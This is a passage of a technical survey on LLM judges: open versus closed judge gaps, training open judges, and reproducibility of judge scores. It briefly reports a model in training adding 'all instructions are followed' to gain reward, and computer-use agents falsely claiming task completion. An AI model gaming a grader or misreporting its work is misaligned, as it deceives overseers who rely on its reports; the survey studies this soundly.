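Newer open models may have narrowed the gap further. The timeline in Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) lists GLM-5 in February 2026, GLM-5.2 in June, Kimi K3 in July and GLM-5.3 in August. IF-RewardBench's published results include none of them. Kimi K2.6 came close to the closed judges in the June tests on research reports and coding records, which suggests that the figures for GLM-4.6 are already out of date.

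### The general lag and the judging lag

Estimates of how far open models are behind closed ones usually concern overall ability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used an index that combines many benchmarks and found, for each open model, the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 when its weights came out on 4 November. This lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

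Other measures of how far open models lag behind closed ones give different results. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its combined index. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Open models may do better on tests that their developers could see and prepare for. Most of the judge benchmarks are public, so such preparation could also make open judges look closer to closed ones than they are.

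A lag in months can also mislead when the leading models improve slowly. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind on Raschka's index when it came out in July 2024. In the 2024 comparison of 38 judges, it was about level with the June 2023 version of GPT-4. By that test it was about 13 months behind, although the best closed judge led it by only about one point in accuracy. For someone choosing a judge, the one-point difference is more informative than the 13 months.

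The general estimates of the gap track the strongest open model available, which may need a lot of expensive hardware or a hosting company to run. Many evaluators instead use a model with 8 or 32 billion parameters. The gap they experience includes the effect of size, so it could remain large even if the best open and closed models were equal.

### Causes that remain untested

None of these studies can show how much of the remaining gap comes from post-training and how much from the original training data, because the closed models' developers disclose little about either. A closed service might also use much more computation per verdict than an open model does, or sample several answers and return one, and outsiders can judge this only roughly from token counts and prices.

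Open models are easier to experiment on. Researchers could take one base model, vary its post-training, and measure how many violations each version finds with the same checklist and the same limit on reasoning. That would show directly whether practice at following instructions, reasoning or criticising other models' work improves a judge most. They could also rerun IF-RewardBench with open and closed models released within a few months of each other. If GPT-5 mini's successors still found more violations than open models of the same age, timing would be an even less likely explanation for the gap.

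## Training open models to grade

Training an open model to judge comes close to the missing experiment on post-training, because the starting model stays the same and researchers can see what the training improves. Since 2023, many groups have tried to train a judge as good as GPT-4 that anyone could download. Their early judges matched GPT-4 mainly on tests that resembled the training data. Some later ones have also done well on outside tests, usually because their developers trained them to correct a particular weakness, such as overlooking violations or preferring polished answers.

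### Copying GPT-4's grades

The first method was to train a smaller open model to reproduce the grades GPT-4 had given to a large number of responses. Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023), in *JudgeLM*, collected answers to 105,000 questions from 11 open models. For each question they drew two answers at random and had GPT-4 score both and explain the scores, once with a reference answer in the prompt and once without. The grades cost about $4,000. They trained Vicuna models with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters on 100,000 of the questions and kept the rest for testing.

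During this kind of training, the model receives the question and the two answers, and the software adjusts the model's parameters to reduce a quantity called the loss:

loss = −[log p(y₁) + log p(y₂) + … + log p(yₙ)]

The y's are the tokens of GPT-4's judgment, and each p is the probability the model assigns to that token given the tokens before it. The loss falls as the model's output gets closer to GPT-4's, whether or not GPT-4's judgment was right.

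Before training, Vicuna-13B failed to produce a pair of scores for 77% of the test questions, whereas the trained models always produced one. The trained models, working without a reference answer, agreed with GPT-4's verdicts on 81.1% (7B), 84.3% (13B) and 89.0% (33B) of the questions, compared with 73.8% for GPT-3.5. The size of the starting model mattered more than the amount of data. In a simpler version of the training, the 33B model reached 85.4% agreement after 3,500 examples, while the 7B model reached 83.7% after 100,000.

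In *Prometheus 2*, Kim and colleagues used the same method with far more varied rubrics. Their data covered 1,000 grading criteria and 20,000 instructions, each with five responses that deserved scores from 1 to 5. Any two of the five make a pair with a known winner, which gives ten pairs per instruction and 200,000 in all. GPT-4 wrote an explanation for every pair. The researchers trained one copy of a model on single scores and another on pairs, and then merged the two sets of weights. The simplest form of merging is a weighted average:

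merged weights = α × (weights trained on scores) + (1 − α) × (weights trained on pairs)

They used a variant of this formula to make a 7B judge from Mistral and a larger one from Mixtral 8x7B. The table shows correlations with human scores on FLASK, a set of 2,000 responses, and with GPT-4's scores on a test they built the same way as their training data.

| Judge | Correlation with people, FLASK | Correlation with an older GPT-4, own test |
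|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B, before training | 0.420 | 0.673 |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 0.555 | 0.898 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.573 | 0.788 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.679 | 0.753 |

Training improved the correlation with both human scores and the older GPT-4's scores. Prometheus 2 correlated with human scores nearly as well as Claude 3 Opus did, which was a good result for an open judge in May 2024. But it reproduced the older GPT-4's scores much better than GPT-4 Turbo did, even though GPT-4 Turbo agreed better with people. A high correlation with the older GPT-4's scores therefore mostly measures how well a judge has learned to grade like that model.

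### What happened on other people's tests

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) evaluated four judge models on one another's tests. JudgeLM and the first Prometheus were trained on GPT-4's grades, PandaLM on GPT-3.5's grades, and Auto-J on human preferences.

| Judge | JudgeLM's test, accuracy | PandaLM's test, accuracy | Auto-J's test, agreement | Prometheus's test, correlation |
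|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM 7B | 82.4% | 68.2% | 45.3% | 0.40 |
| PandaLM 7B | 66.4% | 69.0% | 40.0% | 0.42 |
| Auto-J 13B | 77.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 0.61 |
| Prometheus 13B | 24.6% | 29.0% | 16.2% | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% | 0.74 |

JudgeLM came within two points of GPT-4 Turbo on its own test but fell well behind on the other three. Prometheus beat GPT-4 Turbo on its own test but was nearly useless at comparing pairs of answers, which it had not been trained to do. When the researchers had it score each answer separately and then compared the scores, its accuracy on JudgeLM's test rose from 24.6% to 54.2%, still far below the other judges.

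The trained judges also became less responsive to their prompts. Auto-J detected toxic messages with 87.4% accuracy using a prompt about toxicity and 87.7% using its ordinary prompt about general quality. JudgeLM and PandaLM kept to their usual output format even when the prompt instructed them to explain their reasoning first. A general model can apply a new rubric because it follows instructions, and narrow training seems to have weakened the judges' ability to do so.

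Huang and colleagues then trained DeBERTa, a small older model that classifies text but cannot write it, on the same data. It scored 81.3% on JudgeLM's test, only about one point below JudgeLM. They conclude that these judges work as classifiers for one task. The result also suggests that a model can do well on the test without much understanding. As a remedy, they sent an item to GPT-4 whenever the trained judge gave its own verdict a low probability. This matched GPT-4's accuracy at half the cost but still depends on a closed model.

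On LLMBar's four groups of adversarial pairs, JudgeLM scored between 23% and 47%, and GPT-4 Turbo scored between 64% and 77%. Small models of that period that had not been trained to grade also often scored below chance on these pairs, so JudgeLM's low scores alone do not show that the training did any harm.

### The same model before and after training

We can separate the two explanations using the 2024 comparison of 38 judges, because Liu and colleagues also tested two trained judges and the models they were trained from.

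| Model | LLMBar natural | LLMBar adversarial | MT-Bench | InstruSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 80.5% | 58.9% | 73.0% | 68.7% |
| Prometheus 2, trained from Mixtral | 83.0% | 37.3% | 76.0% | 64.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 70.5% | 43.6% | 72.5% | 61.7% |
| OffsetBias, trained from Llama 3 8B | 88.0% | 79.9% | 80.0% | 74.8% |

Prometheus 2 scored slightly higher than Mixtral on the natural pairs and 22 points lower on the adversarial ones. It had not been trained with the short prompt used in this test, which may explain part of the loss. But it had not been trained with the prompt used on the natural pairs and MT-Bench either, and it improved on Mixtral in both.

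In most grading data the better response also looks better, so a model can reduce its loss by learning to pick the more attractive response without checking the instruction. OffsetBias removed this shortcut by training on pairs in which the bad response is misleadingly attractive. Its 8B judge gained 36 points on the adversarial pairs and matched the original GPT-4. Small open judges of 2024 could therefore judge these pairs well, and their errors came mostly from training data that rewarded the shortcut.

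OffsetBias was trained in the skill that the adversarial pairs test, so its gain on them probably overstates its general improvement. But it also gained 13 points on InstruSum, where the texts are summaries written to specific requests, and 7.5 on MT-Bench. Familiarity with one kind of trick question does not easily explain those gains.

### How a teacher's preferences carry over

A model trained to imitate GPT-4's verdicts is taught GPT-4's errors as correct answers, but it does not learn them all equally. It cannot predict errors that vary at random from one item to the next, so it tends to average them out and can become more consistent than GPT-4. JudgeLM 33B gave the same verdict in both answer orders for 91.4% of pairs, compared with 85.8% for GPT-4. On PandaLM's human-labeled test set, JudgeLM 33B agreed with the human labels 75.2% of the time, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4.

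A consistent preference is different, because the student model can learn it like any other pattern. If GPT-4 scores longer answers half a point too high, the student will probably do the same. Measuring how often the student agrees with GPT-4 cannot show whether it has learned such errors. Suppose GPT-4 is right on 85% of pairs and the student agrees with it on 90%. The student could be right on as many as 95% of pairs, if it differs from GPT-4 only where GPT-4 is wrong, or as few as 75%, if it differs only where GPT-4 is right.

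Inherited preferences weaken one of the main arguments for open judges. Anyone can download and rerun JudgeLM, but it learned to grade from GPT-4, a closed model whose training nobody outside OpenAI can inspect. If GPT-4 gives higher grades to text that resembles its own, a leaderboard that replaces GPT-4 with JudgeLM may keep the same bias. To measure how strong this effect is, researchers would need to train the same model separately on grades from two models with different known preferences.

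### Rewarding correct verdicts

The second method is reinforcement learning. The judge reads an item with a known right answer, writes out its reasoning and gives a verdict, and it does this several times for the same item. A program gives each attempt a reward of 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one. Training then makes the better attempts more likely. In GRPO, a widely used version, the strength of the adjustment depends on how each attempt compares with the rest of its group:

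advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the judge learns nothing from the item.

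Unlike imitation, this method needs only a correct verdict for each item, which a person or a program can supply. The judge can learn its own way of reasoning. But the reward depends only on the verdict, so bad reasoning is also rewarded when it happens to reach the right one. A judge that guesses between "yes" and "no" is right half the time.

In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025), most of them at Meta, trained a judge for long instructions and conversations and measured the same model at each stage. Human experts wrote the rubrics, marked whether responses met each criterion, and gave a short reason for every mark. The researchers first trained the open-weight Llama 4 Maverick to imitate these marks and reasons on about 5,000 prompts. They then used reinforcement learning on about 14,000 prompts, with the reward equal to the share of criteria on which the judge agreed with the experts.

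| Judge | Average F1 against expert labels |
|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick, before training | 0.515 |
| After imitating the experts | 0.656 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.728 |
| o3-mini (closed) | 0.723 |

Imitation produced two thirds of the gain, and reinforcement learning produced the rest, which was just enough for the trained judge to match o3-mini. The reinforcement learning stage also used more prompts, so its gain may come partly from the additional data. The researchers tested on a held-out part of their own data, which gave the trained judge an advantage over o3-mini, a fairly cheap closed model. The result shows that human labels can turn a poor judge into a decent one for a particular style of rubric, but it is much weaker evidence that such a judge can match the best closed ones.

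He and colleagues developed the judge to help train another copy of Maverick to follow instructions. Early on, the model in training started adding claims such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, and judges sometimes rewarded them. The trained judge was less susceptible to this than the original Maverick, and the researchers also added a criterion against such self-praise. The share of AdvancedIF prompts on which Maverick met every criterion rose from 51.4% to 58.1%. o3-mini did this final grading, so the improvement is unlikely to come only from tricks that worked on the trained judge.

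### Trained judges on IF-RewardBench

RM-R1 is another judge trained with reinforcement learning to reason before giving its verdict. In IF-RewardBench, Wen and colleagues tested it and other specialised judges on ranking responses without a checklist. The table gives their Kendall's tau-b scores.

| Judge | Trained to grade | Single requests | Conversations | System prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
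| DeepSeek-V3.2 | No | 0.397 | 0.257 | 0.208 | 0.288 |
| QwQ-32B | No | 0.280 | 0.146 | 0.107 | 0.178 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | Yes | 0.153 | 0.205 | 0.039 | 0.133 |
| Qwen3 32B | No | 0.189 | 0.163 | 0.035 | 0.129 |
| RRM-32B | Yes | 0.144 | 0.069 | 0.004 | 0.072 |
| RM-R1 32B | Yes | 0.114 | 0.075 | −0.032 | 0.052 |
| M-Prometheus 14B | Yes | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.045 | 0.020 |

RM-R1 and M-Prometheus, a later multilingual judge in the Prometheus line, did little better than random. DeepSeek-V3.2 is many times larger than either, so its lead is little evidence about the effect of training. QwQ-32B and Qwen3 32B are fairer comparisons for RM-R1 because they are about the same size, and both ranked responses better without special training as judges. RM-R1 was not trained from either model, so the table doesn't show that training made it worse, but learning to reason about general preferences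 was not enough to make it good at this task.

Skywork-Reward-V2 has a quarter of the parameters of Qwen3 32B and outputs a single score with no explanation, but it did equally well. Reasoning is apparently not essential for a specialised judge in this test, though all the trained judges did far worse than the two closed models.

### Judges trained to check constraints

A more direct approach is to train a judge on the task where open models did worst, which is finding violations of checklist items. Wen, Niu and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen2.5 14B in *IF-CRITIC*. They trained it on output from DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, and put most of their effort into removing DeepSeek-R1's mistakes from the training data.

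DeepSeek-R1 judged each response against its checklist five times, explaining its verdict on every constraint. Two other models then checked the explanations, and the researchers discarded anything either one rejected, about 11% of the material. For length limits, a model picked out the relevant text, a program counted it, and DeepSeek-R1 revised its judgment using the count. The researchers kept the majority verdict on each constraint and dropped constraints on which fewer than three quarters of the verdicts agreed. When they checked 353 of the remaining verdicts by hand, 96% were correct.

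After learning to imitate this material, the student went through a second stage called direct preference optimisation, in which a model learns to prefer a good output to a bad one:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(good) / p₀(good)) − log(p(bad) / p₀(bad))])

Here p is the model's current probability for an output, p₀ is its probability before this stage, σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a setting that scales the comparison. The bad output was one of the student's own critiques with at least one wrong verdict. The good output was the same critique with only the wrong parts replaced, so the training concentrated on the mistakes. When the researchers instead paired completely different critiques, the judge did slightly worse than with no second stage on three of four test sets, and no better on the fourth.

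The table shows F1 for violations when each judge checked the whole list at once. The last column averages the F1 scores for "followed" and "violated" over all four test sets.

| Judge | Access | EvalCritic | CFBench | TRACE | Multi-IF | Average F1, both labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IF-CRITIC 14B | Open-weight, trained | 0.806 | 0.785 | 0.739 | 0.844 | 0.866 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 0.742 | 0.808 | 0.655 | 0.892 | 0.855 |
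| o4-mini | Closed | 0.753 | 0.761 | 0.639 | 0.900 | 0.849 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open-weight, teacher | 0.716 | 0.725 | 0.579 | 0.828 | 0.815 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Open-weight | 0.391 | 0.585 | 0.400 | 0.718 | 0.712 |

IF-CRITIC found violations better than its much larger teacher on all four sets, which shows how much the filtering helped. Its lead over Gemini 3 Pro is less certain. Gemini's average rises to 0.857 when it checks one constraint at a time, and it did better than IF-CRITIC on CFBench and Multi-IF. IF-CRITIC was ahead on TRACE and on EvalCritic, which its own researchers built using checklists from a generator they had trained. Without EvalCritic, the two judges tie at 0.865 when both check whole lists. Matching Gemini 3 Pro is still a striking result for a 14B judge, since much larger open models that weren't trained to grade were far behind.

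The paper's comparison with other specialised judges is less fair. IF-CRITIC chose the right response in 88% to 98% of pairs and RM-R1 in 61% to 77%, but the researchers left out every pair that IF-CRITIC scored as a tie. A judge that misses a violation often scores the pair as a tie, so this removed many of IF-CRITIC's failures.

Using the judges to train other models gives better evidence. Qwen2.5 7B scored 76.1% on the first part of Multi-IF before this training, 78.6% after training with QwQ-32B's verdicts as the reward, and 81.9% after training with IF-CRITIC's. A program checks the responses in this part of the test, so shared preferences between judges cannot explain the difference in scores. Each training step also took three times as long with QwQ-32B as with IF-CRITIC.

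*VerIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) split the judging between a program, which checked length, format and keywords, and QwQ-32B, which judged everything else, such as style. On pairs in which one response broke a constraint, the combination chose correctly 58.1% of the time, compared with 37.4% for QwQ-32B alone and 48.6% for the program alone. Scores can fall below 50% presumably because a tie counts as a failure. The researchers then trained a 7B model on QwQ-32B's verdicts for about 130,000 instructions, and it worked about as well as QwQ-32B as a source of rewards. A small open judge can thus replace a larger one when a program checks constraints such as length, but the study does not show how either judge compares with a closed one.

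### Learning from several judges that agree

*OSReward*, from July 2026, combined imitation and reinforcement learning to train judges of computer-use agents. Each judge reads a record, with screenshots, of what an agent did on a computer or phone and decides whether it completed the task. The most common mistake is believing an agent that wrongly claims to have finished.

The researchers started from Qwen3.5 9B. They had several strong judges label each record, because a single teacher's bias would pass straight into the training data. They kept only the records on which the verdicts were nearly unanimous and the strongest judges did not dissent, which left 96,600 training examples. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on false successes that it already caught on some attempts but missed on others.

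| Judge | Accuracy | Successes accepted | Failures caught | Accuracy, hard cases | Balanced accuracy, hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B, before training | 76.7% | 98.9% | 59.9% | 39.4% | 55.9% |
| OS-Shepherd 9B, after training | 86.1% | 86.6% | 86.0% | 60.2% | 61.9% |
| Average of 17 closed judges | 86.1% | 91.0% | 82.4% | 57.6% | 61.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | 89.7% | 91.1% | 88.9% | 69.7% | 69.7% |

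The trained 9B judge matched the average closed judge on the full set and slightly outperformed it on the hard cases. But that average includes older and cheaper models such as GPT-4o, and Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than the 9B judge, especially on the hard cases. A 35B model trained the same way got almost the same results as the 9B one.

Much of the improvement came from making the judge stricter. About 70% of the hard cases are failures, so a judge can gain accuracy on them by rejecting more records, even if it gets no better at telling failures from successes. Balanced accuracy, which corrects for this, rose by 6 points on the hard cases, while plain accuracy rose by 21. A stricter prompt might have some of the same effect, as it did for some open judges of coding records.

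The greater strictness carried over to three older benchmarks with human-written checking programs. OS-Shepherd 9B was more accurate than any general open judge on OSWorld and AndroidWorld, and close to the best closed judges on WebArena. The researchers estimate that the 51,200 judgments in a modest training run would cost $68 with OS-Shepherd 9B and about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8.

Selecting records by agreement among teachers removes preferences peculiar to one teacher, but not the errors they all share. The strong judges in *OSReward* tended to fail on the same difficult records, and when they were all wrong, the incorrect label stayed in the data. This may be one reason the student's gap with the best closed judges is still widest on hard cases.

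### When the improvement is more than a fit to the test

The evidence of real improvement is strongest for OffsetBias and OS-Shepherd, which both did better than their starting models on several tests that their developers had not built. Both were trained on examples in which a common shortcut gives the wrong judgment. For OffsetBias the shortcut was choosing the more polished response, and for OS-Shepherd it was trusting the agent's own account. JudgeLM and the Prometheus judges were trained on general grades, where such shortcuts usually give the right answer. More data of that kind would probably have raised their scores on similar tests without making them better at judging instruction following.

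IF-CRITIC is the strongest candidate for closing the gap in checklist judging, but it has not been tested on IF-RewardBench, the most relevant outside benchmark. Largely the same researchers published IF-RewardBench four months after IF-CRITIC, and its results cover 22 other judges. A good score on its conversations and system prompts, as well as its single requests, would show that a small trained judge can find the violations that GLM-4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 missed.

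General models can also catch up with a specialised judge quickly. By 2026 the general-purpose Qwen3.5 4B, with its reasoning mode on, performed about as well as OffsetBias on LLMBar, though it was half the size and had not been trained specifically for grading. A trained judge's advantage may therefore last only a year or two unless its developers repeat the training on newer models.

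## Whether a judge's scores can be reproduced

In March 2026 OpenAI shut down the version of GPT-4 that AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard had used as their default judge, so ordinary users can no longer rerun those benchmarks as their makers did. Anyone who has downloaded an open judge can keep running it, but may not get the same scores, because the same model can give different verdicts on different hardware or on the same server at a busier time.

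### Four meanings of reproducibility

People who ask for reproducible scores may want any of four things. Open weights help directly with two of them, repeating a score and inspecting the judge.

| Aim | Test | What open weights contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the same number again | Rerun the same judge on the same responses | The judge stays available, and the user controls its settings |
| Reaching the same conclusion with another judge | Grade the responses with a different model | Little, apart from a wider choice of second judges |
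| Inspecting the judge | Examine its weights and the probability of each token | Full access, though usually not to the training data |
| Being right | Compare the verdicts with trusted labels | Nothing |

A judge's scores can support the same conclusion even when they vary between runs. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a study of models that flatter their users, a judge scored 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the standard deviation of its scores for the same response from 0.07 to 1.01, but the rank correlation between its average scores and the intended order stayed at about 0.88. The test was fairly easy because the responses came from only three widely separated levels.

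Different judges often disagree about closer comparisons. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four closed judges grade ten models, repeating every judgment ten times. The paper checked 15 rankings that most people would expect, such as Claude Opus 4.5 above Opus 4.1. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, 12 of the 15 held in all ten runs. Only 8 held in every run of every judge that tested them, and 10 held in a majority of each judge's runs. On Arena-Hard, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only judge that ranked itself above Qwen3 235B. It may favour its own writing, but the judges may also have differed in how they treated some answers that a length limit had cut off.

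A judge can also reproduce its scores and still be wrong. Qwen3 8B's verdicts, for example, were very consistent but strongly biased by position.

### How closed models change

An early study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 improved at the same task. GPT-4 also became worse at following instructions and made more formatting mistakes in code, and both changes would matter in a judge.

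Users who had chosen a dated version of GPT-4 could have avoided this change for as long as OpenAI offered that version. The risk is greater with a general model name, which the developer can switch to a newer model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

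Neither study tested grading, but Ayyagari compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 as judges. On Arena-Hard, the two versions ranked about 5 of the 45 pairs of models in opposite orders, whereas two runs of the same version differed on about 2. On MT-Bench, Sonnet 4.5 gave the answers an average score of 8.33, and Sonnet 4.6 gave the same answers 7.64. If a benchmark's judge had changed from 4.5 to 4.6 without notice, the models being graded would have seemed to get worse.

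### The retirement of the GPT-4 judges

OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists the dates when models stop working, and OpenAI published a newer list in November 2026. The table combines these dates with the default judges that Lushtaku and colleagues identified. m-Arena-Hard is a translation of Arena-Hard into 23 languages.

| Model version | Benchmark that used it as default judge | Shutdown date |
|---|---|---|
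| gpt-4-1106-preview | AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard v0.1 | 26 March 2026 |
| gpt-4 (gpt-4-0613) | MT-Bench | 23 October 2026 |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | m-Arena-Hard v2.0 | 23 October 2026 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | m-Arena-Hard v0.1 | 14 January 2027 |
| gpt-4.1 | Arena-Hard v2.0 | 14 January 2027 |

The November list of upcoming shutdowns no longer includes the October ones, so they presumably happened on schedule. OpenAI's earlier notice also gave 23 October as a shutdown date for gpt-4-1106-preview, but a developer pointed out in the forum thread *Deprecation notice* that the model had already stopped working in March.

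MT-Bench has the additional problem that its software requests "gpt-4" without specifying a version. By 2026 that name referred to the June 2023 version. Zheng and colleagues published their results in June 2023, so their own tests may have used the March version.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, unless safety or compliance requires less. It announced the retirement of the remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 versions only three months ahead, and its list of model retirements gives no reason. Some customers may be able to keep using a retired model by reserving dedicated computing capacity.

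Retirement also affects recent comparisons of open and closed judges. GPT-5 mini, which found more violations than any open judge in IF-RewardBench, shuts down on 11 December 2026. So does o3, which RubricEval used to help make its labels. Anyone can still download GLM-4.6 and repeat its IF-RewardBench evaluation.

### What happens to a leaderboard

When a benchmark's judge is no longer available, its existing scores remain comparable with each other, but nobody can score a new model on the same scale. Using a different judge for new entries would be misleading. Ayyagari found that the average MT-Bench score for the same ten models was 9.58 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 7.64 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a new model could gain almost two points just from the change of judge.

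The sound solution is to regrade every model with one new judge. This costs little if the benchmark's makers saved the responses. Grading twenty models on Arena-Hard takes 20,000 judgments, which at JudgeArena's prices would cost about $5 with Gemma 4 31B or $83 with Qwen3.5 122B. If nobody saved the responses and the models that wrote them are also no longer available, those models can't be regraded.

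Regrading produces a new leaderboard but does not show whether the old one was fair. Researchers can still study GPT-4's saved verdicts, but they cannot run new experiments on the model, such as reversing the order of the responses or removing company names.

### Replacing an open judge with its next version

Evaluators can cause the same problem themselves by updating an open judge. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested three such updates on research proposals based on submissions to machine-learning conferences. They describe a judge's score with a simple model:

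score = g(w · z + b)

Here z is the judge's assessment of each criterion, such as soundness or novelty, w is the weight it gives each one, b is its general leniency, and g turns the total into a score. If an update changes only b, all the scores move but the order stays the same, and a formula can convert old scores into new ones. If it changes w, some proposals change rank, and only regrading can make the old and new results comparable. If g becomes too flat, almost everything gets the same score.

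| Update | Average change, in standard deviations | Rank correlation between versions | Share of the top 30% that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B to Qwen3.6 27B | 0.33 more lenient | 0.61 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 27B to Gemma 4 31B | 0.11 stricter (may be chance) | 0.51 | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 0.18 | 59% |

Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. That alone tied about 86% of all pairs (0.93²), so which proposals made the top 30% depended heavily on how the researchers broke ties. The model still wrote a specific justification for each proposal, and when asked only to list defects, it found more in flawed proposals than in sound ones. Rewording the prompt restored some of the variation in its scores. On code reviews, it could tell good work from bad. The fault therefore came from this combination of model, prompt and task, and a general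 benchmark might easily have missed it.

Some of the changes in the table are sampling noise, because the judges ran at a temperature of 0.6. Zhang and Yang recommend about 200 test gradings on a fixed set of items before replacing a judge. If the test goes badly, an evaluator can keep using an open judge such as Mistral Small 3.1 indefinitely, but the old version of a closed judge may be available for only a few more months.

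### How rounding can change a verdict at temperature zero

*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) names LLM judging as one of the practices that wrongly rely on a model producing the same text every time at temperature zero. In theory, the text should repeat because the model always chooses the most probable next token at that setting.

To calculate the probabilities, the computer adds long lists of numbers and rounds as it goes, so the total can depend on the order in which it adds them. Suppose it kept only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

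The order of additions can depend on how busy the server is. Servers process requests from several users together in a batch, and their software divides up the additions differently for small and large batches. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies this as the main reason hosted models' outputs vary at temperature zero. The same batch on the same machine gives the same result, but users cannot control who else is sending requests.

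The differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens are almost equally probable. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model assigned a probability of 49.75% to "know" and 43.91% to "have" in one run, but 46.64% to "know" and 46.65% to "have" in another. The model therefore chose a different word in the second run, and the rest of its answer diverged. In a judge, the two tokens could be "A" and "B", or two words early in its reasoning that lead to different analyses.

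Long reasoning gives the judge many more chances to diverge. If each token has a small probability ε of changing, the probability that at least one of n tokens changes is:

P = 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

If each token had a hypothetical 1 in 2,000 chance of changing when the judge is rerun, a one-token verdict would change 0.05% of the time, but 63% of 2,000-token explanations would differ somewhere. Many of those explanations would still reach the same verdict.

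Yuan and colleagues measured the effect in BF16, a common 16-bit number format, with two types of GPU (the processors that run these models), two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. Across the 12 combinations, the accuracy of a 7B reasoning model on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.2 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for Qwen2.5 7B, which does not reason at length. AIME has only 30 problems, which exaggerates the effect. On a test with 500 problems, the figures were 1.0 and 0.8. Switching to 32-bit numbers reduced the standard deviations to nearly zero but needs more computation, and twice the memory if the weights are stored in 32 bits.

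### How often verdicts change

Ayyagari ran every judge at temperature zero without changing the model version. The table shows the probability that two runs gave different verdicts on the same pair of responses.

| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9% | 5.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 9.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | – |

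If a judge chooses one response in *a* of its ten runs and the other in the rest, *a*(10 − *a*) / 45 of the pairs of runs disagree. A split of seven to three gives 47%. Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. On the remaining 12.5%, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time, which gives the overall disagreement rate of 4.9%.

Most of these changes cancelled out in the rankings. Gemini's top five models were the same in all ten runs, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's top three on Arena-Hard differed in more than half of the pairs of runs. A perfectly repeatable judge would not have made the leaderboard much more precise. With Gemini as the judge, the 500 Arena-Hard prompts were too few to separate 6 of the 9 pairs of neighbouring models, and the number was still 6 when Ayyagari removed the variation between runs from the calculation.

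In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) repeated 29 comparisons with GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini as judges. At a temperature of 1, on average about 14% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on the same pair. At temperature zero, the share was 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other. The order of the responses also varied at random between trials, so position bias may explain some of the changes that remained at temperature zero.

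These judges were all closed. *Instability Floors* (2026), a study of medical AI agents, gives some evidence about open models at temperature zero. Three of the four models the researchers ran on their own machines became completely stable, and the fourth nearly did. The open-weight gpt-oss-20b, which a hosting company ran, still varied slightly. Because the models differ, the comparison cannot prove that hosting caused the variation, but it fits the explanation about shared servers.

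### Making the output identical

Thinking Machines Lab wrote routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how developers built these routines into SGLang, a widely used program for running open models. In 50 trials with Qwen3 8B, one prompt produced 18 different outputs in normal mode and one in deterministic mode. SGLang can also repeat outputs at higher temperatures if the user fixes the seed, the number that determines the random choices.

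The deterministic mode made SGLang about 34% slower on average, compared with 61.5% for the first version of the method. A grading job that normally takes ten minutes would take a little over thirteen. This delay is minor for an occasional published evaluation but considerable when a judge grades millions of responses during training.

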